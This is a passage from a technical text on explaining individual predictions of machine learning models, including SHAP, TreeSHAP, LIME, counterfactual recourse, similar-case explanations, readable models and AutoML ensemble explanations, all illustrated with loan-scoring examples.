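Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every coalition included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. According to *RelShap* (2026), the algorithm lists every coalition instead of sampling if the limit is high enough to include them all.

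Running the model usually takes most of the computing time. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, one explanation requires 200,000 predictions. Choosing the coalitions well makes the estimates more accurate without requiring more predictions. A common technique is to pair each coalition with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) explain why this works so well by proving that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions gives exactly the same estimates as a richer formula that also has a term for every pair of features.

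Newer methods use earlier results to choose each coalition. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to find the pair of coalitions that would give the most information about the Shapley values. Choosing takes time, so the method is worthwhile only when predictions are slow. In the paper's experiments, it beat the best non-adaptive methods on average for the same total computing time when each prediction took at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand predictions were enough. A large stacked ensemble could be slow enough to benefit, but a small set of trees is usually much faster.

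**TreeSHAP.** For models made of decision trees, software can calculate exact Shapley values without listing the coalitions. The most widely used version needs the applicant's row and the trees, including the number of training rows that passed through each branch, but no background rows. Lundberg and colleagues describe how the algorithm scores a coalition by moving down each tree from the top. If a split uses a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the number of training rows that passed through that branch.

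Suppose the third lender's model is a single tree that splits first on late payments, and that 60% of its training rows had none. With only Ben's short history present, the algorithm gives a score of 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.50.

Repeating this for every coalition would still take too long. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once and, as Lundberg and colleagues explain, tracks the proportion of all coalitions that reaches each leaf. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in each and D their depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, this is about 230,000. The running time for going through the coalitions one by one would grow with T × L × p × 2^p, where p is the number of features. For the same trees and 20 features, this is about 134 billion. These figures show how the work grows and are not exact counts of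 operations.

Only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's part of the calculation, so columns that the trees do not use add very little computing time. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the D² in the formula to D. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Yu, 2026) describes a version whose speed hardly depends on depth, and which ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on 12 XGBoost benchmarks on an ordinary processor. For tree models, computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to give people only a global ranking.

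### When the shares are not probabilities

A share of +1.10 in a TreeSHAP explanation of a loan applicant's risk is probably in log-odds, so it does not mean that the feature added 110 percentage points to the risk. If an event has probability P, its odds are P / (1 − P), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Many classifiers add up their trees' outputs in log-odds and convert only the total into a probability. The function that turns a probability into log-odds is an example of a link function.

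According to H2O's documentation, the contributions from its tree models add up to this raw total and not to the final probability. DataRobot's *Individual Prediction Explanations* documentation gives the rule for SHAP values as

sum of shares = link(P) − link(P₀),

where P is the prediction and P₀ is the baseline prediction.

Suppose that another lender's model multiplies an applicant's odds of default by 3 for a late payment and by 9 for a short history:

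| Applicant | Odds | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| Late payment only | 1 to 3 | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| Short history only | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both | 3 to 1 | +1.10 | 0.75 |

In log-odds, the late payment always adds 1.10 and the short history always adds 2.20, so the order in which they are added does not matter. In probabilities, the order matters because each problem adds more when the other is already present. The late payment adds 0.15 on its own and 0.25 for someone with a short history. The short history adds 0.40 on its own and 0.50 for someone with a late payment. The two separate effects sum to 0.55, but both problems together raise the probability by 0.65. The same log-odds share can therefore change the probability by different amounts for different people.

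Raising e to the power of a feature's log-odds share turns the share into a multiplier, so +1.10 becomes "multiplies the odds by 3". This conversion is exact, but most people find the result hard to interpret. DataRobot suggests the same step for models that use a plain logarithm as the link function, where it gives a multiplier for the prediction itself. DataRobot advises users who need shares that add up to choose a model with no link function.

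H2O can also rescale the contributions so that they add up to the prediction, but according to H2O, the results are only approximate SHAP values. For an applicant with both problems, rescaling would give 0.22 and 0.43, which are close to but different from the Shapley values calculated directly from the probabilities, 0.20 and 0.45.

The baseline can also mislead when it is an average of log-odds. If two past applicants have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.50, their average probability is 0.26, but their average log-odds convert back to a probability of 0.125. A chart that started from 0.125 and labelled it "average risk" would show less than half the actual average.

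### What it means for a feature to be absent

When the baseline is a group of people, software can fill in an absent feature in two ways. The marginal method takes values from anyone in the group, regardless of the applicant's other features, so it can produce impossible combinations such as a pregnant man, just as shuffling a column can. The conditional method avoids this by taking values only from people who match the applicant on the features that are present.

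The two methods can give different explanations even for a very simple model. Suppose that the model's output is just X₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the table also contains X₂, an exact copy of X₁ that the model never uses. For a person with X₁ = 1, the coalitions have these scores:

| Features present | Marginal method | Conditional method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
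| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ in the third row. The marginal method leaves X₁ at its average of 0.5, while the conditional method uses only people with X₂ = 1, all of whom also have X₁ = 1. Averaging over the two orders gives X₁ a share of 0.5 and X₂ a share of 0 under the marginal method, and 0.25 each under the conditional method.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to support the marginal method. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes those inputs in the outside world, so one should find the effect of an input by setting it to a value and leaving the others unchanged. Changing X₂ would never change this model's output, so its share should be zero. Because of this causal reasoning, researchers also call marginal attributions interventional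 and conditional ones observational.

Sundararajan and Najmi also warn that conditional explanations may wrongly suggest that a model violates a fairness rule, by giving a large share to a forbidden feature the model does not use. They trained a linear model on ten features from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of them. The conditional method gave non-zero shares to the seven unused features, while a method that filled in absent features from a fixed baseline gave them zero.

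In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a lending website. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable because the model was linear in log-odds, so setting a feature to its average removes exactly its marginal share from the log-odds. The test confirms that marginal shares describe the model's behaviour, but it does not show that real applicants could make such changes.

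One argument for the conditional method is that the marginal method creates unrealistic rows. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, argues that the model's output for such rows has little practical relevance. In the example above, every real person has X₁ = X₂, yet the marginal method also runs the model on rows where X₁ and X₂ differ.

This can make an explanation depend on an accident of training. A model that computes 2X₁ − X₂ gives every real person the same prediction as one that computes X₁. The marginal method would now give the person shares of +1 and −0.5, while the conditional shares would still be 0.25 each. In a real table, a model may just as arbitrarily rely on one of two near-identical columns or on a mixture of them.

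The conditional method also suits questions about the world rather than about one model. Chen and colleagues tested this by using the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by their conditional shares recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal shares. Using a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes also helped, because even its marginal shares reflected the correlations better.

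Giving an unused feature a share of the prediction can even be useful in an audit. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,535 people with a model that did not use body mass index. The conditional method still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could use this method to look for signs that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its builders removed, though Chen and colleagues point out that a simple check of correlations can serve the same purpose.

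Conditional shares are harder to calculate because the software has to estimate what the absent features would be for people like the applicant. One approach trains a separate model for each coalition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) instead uses TabPFN, a pretrained model that needs no retraining for each coalition. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of the paper's tests and only slightly worse than the best method in the rest. The tests used only tables small enough to go through every coalition.

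Tools labelled "SHAP" may use different methods. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but approximated them with a marginal calculation. Olsen and Christensen write that the conditional version "has become standard". Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, write that the marginal version "has proven dominant" and that the most common software uses it. The usual form of TreeSHAP is not exactly conditional or marginal. It averages over branches, weighting each by the number of training rows that reached it, so it reflects correlations only as far as the trees' splits do. If a tree used only X₁, this method would give the unused copy a share of zero.

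Oracle's AutoMLx lets users choose between the two methods. "Interventional" is the default for classification and regression, and Oracle recommends it to users who mainly want to learn about the model. "Observational" is the default for anomaly detection, and Oracle recommends it to users who are using the model only to learn about relationships in the data. With "observational", a feature the model ignores can receive importance if some other model could have used it. Switching from "interventional" to "observational" could therefore change shares of 0.5 and 0 to 0.25 and 0.25, even though the model and the person stay the same. If the user picks TreeSHAP, the software ignores this setting.

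For an applicant who wants to know how the lender's model produced her score, the interventional setting is the better default because it gives no share to features the model never used. When some features are near-copies of each other, reporting one share for the whole group is safer. In the example above, X₁ and X₂ together get 0.5 under both methods, and they still do if the model computes 2X₁ − X₂.

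### LIME: a simple model for the neighbourhood of one case

LIME, a method from 2016, does not start from a rule for dividing a score. It fits a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original's predictions, but only for cases close to the one in question. For a loan applicant, it works as follows:

1. Perturb the case: create many artificial applicants by changing some of the applicant's values.
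2. Run the original model on all of them and record its predictions.
3. Give each artificial applicant a weight that is larger the closer he or she is to the real one.
4. Fit a linear model to the predictions, so that errors on close cases count most, with a penalty that keeps the number of features small.
5. Report the coefficients as the explanation.

In Lundberg and Lee's notation, step 4 looks for the linear model g that minimises

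Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where z runs over the artificial applicants, f is the original model, π(z) is the weight and Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity.

The user or the software chooses the width of the neighbourhood, which is how quickly the weights fall with distance, and this choice can change the result. With two features, there are only four possible applicants. If Ben has a weight of 1, anyone who differs from him in one feature has a weight of w, and anyone who differs in both has a weight of w², then the coefficients without a complexity penalty are (0.50 + 0.10w) / (1 + w) for the late payment and (0.60 + 0.20w) / (1 + w) for the short history.

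| Neighbourhood | w | Late payment | Short history | Surrogate's score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Everyone counts equally | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A very narrow neighbourhood gives nearly the same figures as changing one feature at a time. When everyone counts equally, the coefficients match the Shapley values, but this does not generally hold with more than two features. The surrogate becomes less accurate for Ben as the neighbourhood grows, because a linear model cannot reproduce the joint effect of his two problems. At the widest setting it scores him at 0.70, while the real model gave him 0.80. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies local accuracy as an important difference between SHAP and the original LIME.

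With a numeric feature, the width can even reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose that an applicant has asked for a $10,000 loan, and that the model would give these scores for loans of other sizes:

| Loan | $7,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $12,000 | $13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If LIME gives equal weight to the three loans from $9,000 to $11,000 and none to the rest, the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.10 per $1,000. If it weights all seven loans equally, the line falls by about 0.04 per $1,000. The applicant would conclude from the first line that asking for less would help, and from the second that asking for more would. No straight line can show both that a $9,000 loan would lower the score to 0.30, which is still too high for approval, and that a $7,000 loan would raise it to 0.60.

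A very narrow neighbourhood does not always give a useful explanation. A tree's output stays flat between cut points and then jumps, so if no cut point falls within the neighbourhood, every coefficient is zero. It would then look as if no feature mattered, even for someone with a very high score.

The user also chooses how strongly to penalize complexity. If the user allows only one feature and everyone is weighted equally, LIME keeps Ben's short history with a coefficient of 0.40 and drops his late payment. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but Ben would not learn that the late payment raised his score. LIME also usually generates its perturbations at random, so a second run can give different coefficients.

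Lundberg and Lee derived KernelSHAP from LIME by removing the complexity penalty and replacing LIME's distance weights, which they describe as heuristic, with the only weights that yield Shapley values. The user no longer has to choose a kernel width, but still has to choose a baseline and a way to fill in absent features. Oracle also offers LIME-style surrogates in AutoMLx, including its own version that samples the neighbourhood more systematically, but recommends them only to advanced users.

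## Counterfactuals, similar cases and models that can be read directly

A refused applicant may care less about how her score divides than about what would have got her the loan. Suppose a fourth lender refuses everyone above 0.50. Its model gives the same four scores as Ben's lender but uses different features:

| | Low card debt | High card debt |
|---|---|---|
| No past bankruptcy | 0.10 | 0.20 |
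| Past bankruptcy | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Carla has high card debt and a past bankruptcy, so she scores 0.80. Her Shapley values are 0.30 for the debt and 0.40 for the bankruptcy, so a ranked explanation would put the bankruptcy first. She would score 0.30 with low card debt and 0.20 without the bankruptcy, and either change alone would get her approved. She can't undo the bankruptcy, so her only recourse is to reduce the debt, which a letter naming only the top feature would not mention.

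### Finding the nearest approved case

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have received the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement, the software looks for the changed case x′ that minimises

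λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′),

where x is the applicant's real case, f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d is the distance between the two cases. The software leaves the model alone, adjusts x′, and raises λ until the score of x′ is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, because a single search can miss the nearest case. The different results can also serve as alternative explanations.

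The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between an applicant's value for feature k and the median value. Suppose it is $10,000 for yearly income and 1 for the number of credit cards. A raise of $5,000 then counts as a distance of 0.5, and cancelling two cards counts as 2. The search would prefer the raise, although most people would find it much easier to cancel the cards. A feature that varies widely between people may still be hard for one person to change.

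Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race. With plain squared distances, the search produced nonsensical values, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student. With the distance above, the earlier grades stayed the same. To give one black student an average predicted score, the counterfactual raised the exam result from 28.0 to 33.5 and changed the student's race to white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the model's predictions depend on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not prove that the model ignores race, since it describes only one way to reach a different score.

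This search follows the slope of the model's output, so it suits neural networks but not trees, whose output is flat between cut points. For tree ensembles, software can test many candidate cases, or translate the trees into logical constraints and have a solver find the nearest case that satisfies them.

Later work adds four demands to closeness:

- Plausibility: the changed case should resemble real ones, which rules out negative grades.
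- Sparsity: it should change few features, so that people can understand it.
- Diversity: the applicant should see several different routes to approval.
- Actionability: she should be able to make the change.

Sparsity and plausibility can conflict in a counterfactual. One that raises only income is sparse, but one that also includes a new job may be more plausible.

Software can account for actionability only if someone specifies which changes are possible. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) show how to turn plain statements into constraints, such as that age cannot change at will, that a count of late payments must stay a whole number, and that a longer account history means a higher age. Oracle's AutoMLx lets users hold some features fixed and set permitted ranges for others when it searches for counterfactuals.

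Cheon and colleagues also tested how often attributions point to a useful change. They trained a logistic regression on data about 5,842 people with home-equity credit lines, and it refused 56.1% of them. Of those refused, 41.0% could have won approval by changing one feature, 36.8% could have done so only by changing several together, and 22.2% had no recourse. For each person, the researchers listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, changing any one feature alone would not have won approval.

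Those figures make the two methods look worse than they are, because 59% of the people had no such feature. Even among the rest, SHAP found one for only about 55%, and LIME for about 18%. Both methods were designed to explain scores, so this is a failure only if a lender presents their output as advice.

Even a useful feature can mislead an applicant who does not know how far to change it, or in which direction. Using a different dataset and an XGBoost model, Cheon and colleagues found that one person who was using 99% of their available credit would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have been approved only if they earned at least 581 less. A counterfactual at least gives the amount and the direction, so a builder who reads the one about income will see that something is wrong with the model.

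### When changing an input does not change the risk

Carla's counterfactual describes how the model behaves. If the lender enters low card debt, the model returns 0.30, but paying off the card would not necessarily cut her chance of default to 30%. Suppose an irregular income leads people both to run up card debt and to default, and the lender's table has no column for income regularity. Card debt is then a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the real cause. If Carla pays off her card with a loan from her brother, her score falls to 0.30 but her true risk stays at 0.80.

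*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) explains that models learn any association that helps them predict, whether or not the feature causes the outcome. Someone who changes a non-causal feature may therefore flip the prediction without changing the outcome itself. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

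To tell Carla that repaying her debt would make her a safer borrower, the lender would need evidence that debt itself causes default among people like her. It would have to rule out causes of both debt and default, such as an irregular income, and know what else repayment would change, since she might empty her savings to pay off the card. A randomised trial that helped some borrowers repay their debts could supply part of this evidence. Otherwise the lender needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature and the outcome arise from their causes. An AutoML run does not produce one, because it optimises only for predictive accuracy.

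Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided causal models, which they considered very hard to build and to explain to the public. They also pointed out that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, which requires no causal knowledge. If the bankruptcy on Carla's file belongs to someone else with the same name, she can see from the score of 0.20 that correcting the file would get her the loan.

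For advice about what to do, *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) proposes recommending only actions that improve the real outcome, and designing decision systems that stay accurate after people have acted. It shows that this leads to both improvement and acceptance if the causal knowledge is correct. Few lenders could have correct causal knowledge for every feature in a large table. Those that don't should state only what would change the score, without promising anything about the borrower's risk.

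### Advice that expires

People need time to act on advice, and the lender may have a new model by the time they reapply. The advice can also make the new model stricter. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers with a bankruptcy and low card debt defaulted at a rate of 30%. Another 1,000 people then follow the lender's advice by moving their card debt elsewhere, get their loans, and default at a rate of 80%. A model retrained on both groups would give people with this combination a score of 0.55. The lender would then refuse all of them, including those who never had card debt. If only 500 people had followed the advice, the new score would be 0.47 and the advice would still work.

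*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets a standard that rules out such luck. Recourse meets it only if the retrained model also accepts the people the old model would have accepted, however much of the new data comes from people who acted on advice. Avasarala and colleagues study the whole cycle of advice, response and retraining for linear scoring models, and prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people respond weakly enough, for instance because acting takes a lot of effort or money. In their experiments, which included real credit data, models that took causal effects into account gave people less reason to game the system.

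Advice can also fail when nobody games the system. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example with two places and four applicants. The two who miss out learn that they need a score of 0.51. Both reach it and reapply, but a newcomer scores higher, so one of them misses out again. Ceccon and colleagues therefore train a system to pick a target score high enough to last for a set period. In simulations, it struck a better balance than existing methods between advice that lasts and advice that applicants can achieve.

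General trends, such as a change in incomes, can have the same effect even if the model stays fixed. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) added simulated trends to a loan dataset. At first, 92% of the recommendations from one standard method worked, but fifty time steps later only 13% did. A method that forecast the trend still succeeded in 72% of cases on average, but its results varied greatly between runs, and it needs a good forecast.

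Robust recourse is a common defence that requires a bigger change so that the applicant would satisfy most possible future models. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) examined its drawbacks in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. Longer-lasting advice tended to push people towards the profiles most common among successful cases, which usually reflect the majority group. In most settings, it was also associated with a larger gap between groups in the effort required.

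Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should share the burden. When it updates its model, it can train several that are about equally accurate and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If a random new model would accept Carla with probability p, the chance that at least one of k models would is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.5 and five models, the formula gives 97%. It covers only one person, while a lender has to choose one model for everybody, and different models may preserve the advice given to different people. In the experiments, choosing among ten models still preserved more of the advice than taking one at random. The idea suits AutoML because the tool trains many models anyway, and the lender could add a leaderboard column showing how much of the advice each model preserves.

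### Explaining a prediction by similar cases

A doctor who receives a risk score may find it helpful to see what happened to similar patients. The simplest way to find them is a nearest-neighbour search, which lists the past cases closest to the new one. The measure of closeness matters here too, because two borrowers can have similar incomes and ages but differ greatly in the features that drive the model's predictions.

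The method in Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* therefore compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each case on the way to its prediction. Two cases are close if their embeddings are similar. The method does not support tree-based models, so it would not work for the tree ensembles that AutoML often builds from tables. For a forest, software can instead calculate the share of trees in which two cases end in the same leaf. If Carla and a past borrower share a leaf in 150 of 200 trees, their similarity is 0.75.

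Similar cases can show how far to trust a prediction. In Google Cloud's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu rather than a cold. If all the similar patients also had flu, the doctor can be more confident in the prediction. If some had colds, the doctor has reason to look more closely. Similar cases can also help a developer trace a mistake. When a model mistakes a bird for a plane and all the similar training pictures are dark silhouettes of planes, the model probably needs more training pictures of birds in silhouette. If most of the similar pictures show birds, the data were adequate and the model failed to learn from them.

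SimplEx, a method from 2021, gives the similar cases weights. It looks for a weighted average of past cases whose embedding comes as close as possible to the new one. Suppose that a network represents an applicant as (4, 2) and three past borrowers as (2, 2), (6, 0) and (6, 4). Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% reproduce the applicant exactly:

0.50 × (2, 2) + 0.25 × (6, 0) + 0.25 × (6, 4) = (4, 2).

The explanation is that the model treats her as half like the first borrower and a quarter like each of the others. If no weighted mix of past cases comes close to matching her, those cases offer little support for the prediction. Imrie, Cebere and colleagues (2022) include SimplEx in *AutoPrognosis 2.0*, an AutoML tool for building medical risk models.

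A list of similar borrowers does not show an applicant which feature counted against her or what she could change. It is also a small sample, so even if four out of five similar borrowers defaulted, her own risk could still be well below 80%.

Showing an applicant similar cases can reveal private information about other people. A borrower's income, debts and the date of her oldest account may be enough for an acquaintance to recognise her, even if the lender removes her name. The lender's analyst may already have access to these records, but a refused applicant is not entitled to them. Showing the applicant an average of several similar borrowers would reduce the risk, but would lose the detail that makes examples persuasive. Counterfactuals raise a similar concern when the software returns a real past applicant as the changed case, and De Toni and colleagues note that recourse methods can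 leak private data.

### Models simple enough to read

Nobody needs a separate explanation of a model that people can read. In a scorecard, each fact about the applicant adds a fixed number of points, and the total corresponds to a risk. The lender whose model multiplied the odds of default by 3 for a late payment and by 9 for a short history could print its entire model as a scorecard, with one point for the late payment and two for the short history:

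| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

An applicant with both problems can see why her risk is 75% and what it would be without either of them.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) has a similar structure but learns a curve for each feature instead of a fixed number of points:

log-odds = b + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

b is a constant, gⱼ is the curve for feature j, and gⱼₖ is a table for a pair of features whose effects depend on each other. The software builds the curves from many small trees, each using one feature, and then adds the most useful pairs. To explain a prediction, it reads one value from each curve and table. A version that added scores directly could show Carla's 0.80 as 0.10 for everyone, 0.10 for card debt, 0.20 for the bankruptcy and 0.40 for having both. Shapley values would not show the 0.40 separately.

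A readable model is not necessarily causal. If card debt is only a proxy for an irregular income, it is still a proxy in a scorecard. A scorecard also has to be short, because one with 461 features would be little help to a child-welfare screener who has ten minutes per case.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. One of her reasons is that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because an explanation that always gave the same answers could replace the model. Rudin also argued that complex models often have little or no advantage on tables with meaningful columns, and that analysts who can read a model find faults in their data. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, that predicted new arrests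 about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

The point about wrong explanations applies most directly to surrogates such as LIME. Exact Shapley values match the model's score, but a reader cannot use them to work out what the model would do in another case.

Whether a readable model is less accurate than a black box depends on the kind of model. Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023) write in *XAutoML* that readable models such as linear ones usually perform worse. InterpretML, the Microsoft library that includes EBMs, publishes a comparison based on the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On census income data, logistic regression scored 0.907, XGBoost 0.927 and the EBM 0.928. On a small set of heart patients, the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851. The comparison comes from the EBM's own developers and covers only five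 datasets. It also predates pretrained models such as TabFM, so the best black boxes may now have a larger lead.

A small loss of accuracy can still matter. One percentage point on 20,000 applications is 200 more wrong predictions, and a lender has to weigh them against the faults that a readable model would help it find. AutoML makes the two kinds of model easy to compare. The lender can run the tool once with every type of model and once with only readable ones, then test the best model from each run on the same new cases.

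### Restricting the search or converting the winner

Zöller and colleagues report that Freitas restricted AutoML to interpretable models and found no significant loss of performance. That supports Rudin's view, although a test on few or small datasets could miss a modest loss.

Some tools partly restrict the models they build. In Driverless AI, setting interpretability to 7 or higher leads to fewer features and simpler transformations, and makes each feature's effect run in only one direction. This last restriction could prevent a model from rejecting an applicant it would have approved at a lower income, but the final model may still contain too many trees to read.

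A readable final model also does not explain the earlier steps, as Zöller and colleagues point out. An applicant could see on her scorecard that she got two points for a short credit history without learning that the software had filled in a missing date for her oldest account.

AutoPrognosis 2.0 searches 22 types of classifier, combines the best models into an ensemble, and can then convert an optimised model into a risk equation. It does this with symbolic regression, which tries combinations of arithmetic operations and functions to find a formula that closely matches the model's predictions. Imrie and colleagues included this option partly because some medical bodies, such as the American Joint Committee on Cancer, require explicit risk equations.

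If doctors act on the equation's own output, the equation is a readable model whose accuracy the clinic should test separately from the ensemble's. If they act on the ensemble's output, the equation is only a surrogate. Suppose the ensemble estimates a patient's risk at 0.28, the equation estimates it at 0.22, and the clinic treats everyone above 0.25. The clinic would treat the patient, but the equation meant to explain that decision puts her below the threshold.

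## Which model and which features an AutoML explanation describes

AutoML software can, by default, explain a prediction with a simpler model than the one that made it. The user may not notice this substitution, unlike a clinic that deliberately explains its ensemble with a simpler equation.

### One applicant, two models

H2O's open-source AutoML has a function that explains the prediction for one row, using either a single model or a whole AutoML run. For a whole run, the function plots SHAP contributions for the top tree-based model, according to *Model Explainability*, H2O's guide to the function. But the model ranked first on the leaderboard may be a stacked ensemble.

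The lender refused the loan applicant because her ensemble score of 0.28 was above its cutoff of 0.25. If the lender's tool followed H2O's rule and CatBoost was its best single model, the tool would instead explain CatBoost's score of 0.21, so the lender would be explaining its refusal with a model that would have approved her.

The reasons could differ too. Suppose that each base model's average score for past applicants is 0.10, and that the attributions are as follows:

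| Model | Weight | Late payments | Short history | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1/3 | +0.06 | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Extra trees | 1/3 | +0.20 | +0.06 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Random forest | 1/6 | +0.15 | +0.07 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| XGBoost | 1/6 | +0.11 | +0.07 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| Ensemble | – | +0.13 | +0.07 | −0.02 | 0.28 |

CatBoost's explanation puts her short credit history first. In the ensemble, her late payments counted almost twice as much as her history.

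A careful user of H2O can notice that the explanation describes a different model, because the plot's title names the model and the function also prints the leaderboard with each model's prediction for the row. The user also has to check which model H2O's global ranking describes, because H2O does not calculate variable importance for stacked ensembles and shows the best base model's ranking instead.

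*H2O Release 3.44* added SHAP values for stacked ensembles. The user has to supply a background dataset, the rows that serve as the baseline. The base models and the combiner (the model that turns their predictions into one) must also be types that support the method, such as boosted trees, random forests and generalized linear models. To explain a refusal, H2O suggests a background of applicants who only just qualified, an approach it traces to US regulatory commentary on credit denials.

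In H2O's current code, a background dataset also affects which model the function explains. With one, the function explains the leader of the run, or omits the plot if the leader does not support SHAP. Without one, it still explains the top tree-based model. Adding a background dataset may therefore change both the model and the baseline, so the difference between the two plots may not come from the baseline alone.

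*Generate Model Explanations for a single row*, the function's reference page, warns that the option can take more time and memory. That may be why it is not the default. H2O compares every row with every background row, so explaining 1,000 applicants against 1,000 others produces a million rows of intermediate results for each model.

### When a weighted average of attributions is exact

The bottom row of the table is the weighted average of the rows above it. For late payments,

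0.06 × 1/3 + 0.20 × 1/3 + 0.15 × 1/6 + 0.11 × 1/6 = 0.13.

This is exactly the ensemble's Shapley value, by the linearity axiom. The ensemble's score is F(x) = Σ wₘ fₘ(x), where fₘ is a base model and wₘ is its weight. If the software fills in absent features in the same way for every base model, the ensemble's score for any coalition S is also a weighted sum:

v(S) = Σ wₘ vₘ(S).

The Shapley formula only subtracts such scores from one another, multiplies the differences by fixed numbers and adds them up. The weights therefore carry through, and feature i gets

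φᵢ = Σ wₘ φᵢₘ,

where φᵢₘ is its share in base model m.

The result holds only if the base models share one baseline and the attributions are on the scale that the ensemble averages. Suppose two equally weighted models give an applicant probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90. An ensemble that averages probabilities gives her 0.70. If the software averages the attributions in log-odds instead, the total converts back to 0.75, not the 0.70 the lender used.

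Tools handle this differently. *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, the guide to explanations in H2O's commercial product Driverless AI, describes blending the Shapley values on the link scale, such as log-odds, using the ensemble's own weights. *Explanations*, the documentation of CaTabRa, an open-source tool that automates much of the analysis of tabular data, describes a more cautious approach. CaTabRa explains each member of an ensemble separately and does not combine the results for classifiers, because some attributions may refer to probabilities and others to log-odds. The documentation advises users to compare the explanations qualitatively. This avoids a wrong total, but a loan officer then has several explanations of one score.

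Other methods use weights that differ from the ensemble's. *Weighted Mean SHAP and CI for Robust Feature Assessment in ML Grid* (2026), the manual for an R package, describes weighting each base model's SHAP values by that model's performance. This can help a researcher find features that matter across many good models, but it does not explain a particular ensemble's score, because the ensemble may give little weight to an accurate model that duplicates another.

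In *Predicting Acute Cerebrovascular Events in Stroke Alerts Using Large-Language Models*, Erekat, Downes and colleagues (2025) used records of 16,512 stroke alerts in a New York hospital network to predict which alerts reflected a real stroke or similar event. They used an AutoML pipeline to train five models on different parts of the patients' structured records, and they trained a sixth on clinical notes. One of the five was a stack with 132 features, in which a generalized linear model combined two boosted-tree models, a random forest and another generalized linear model.

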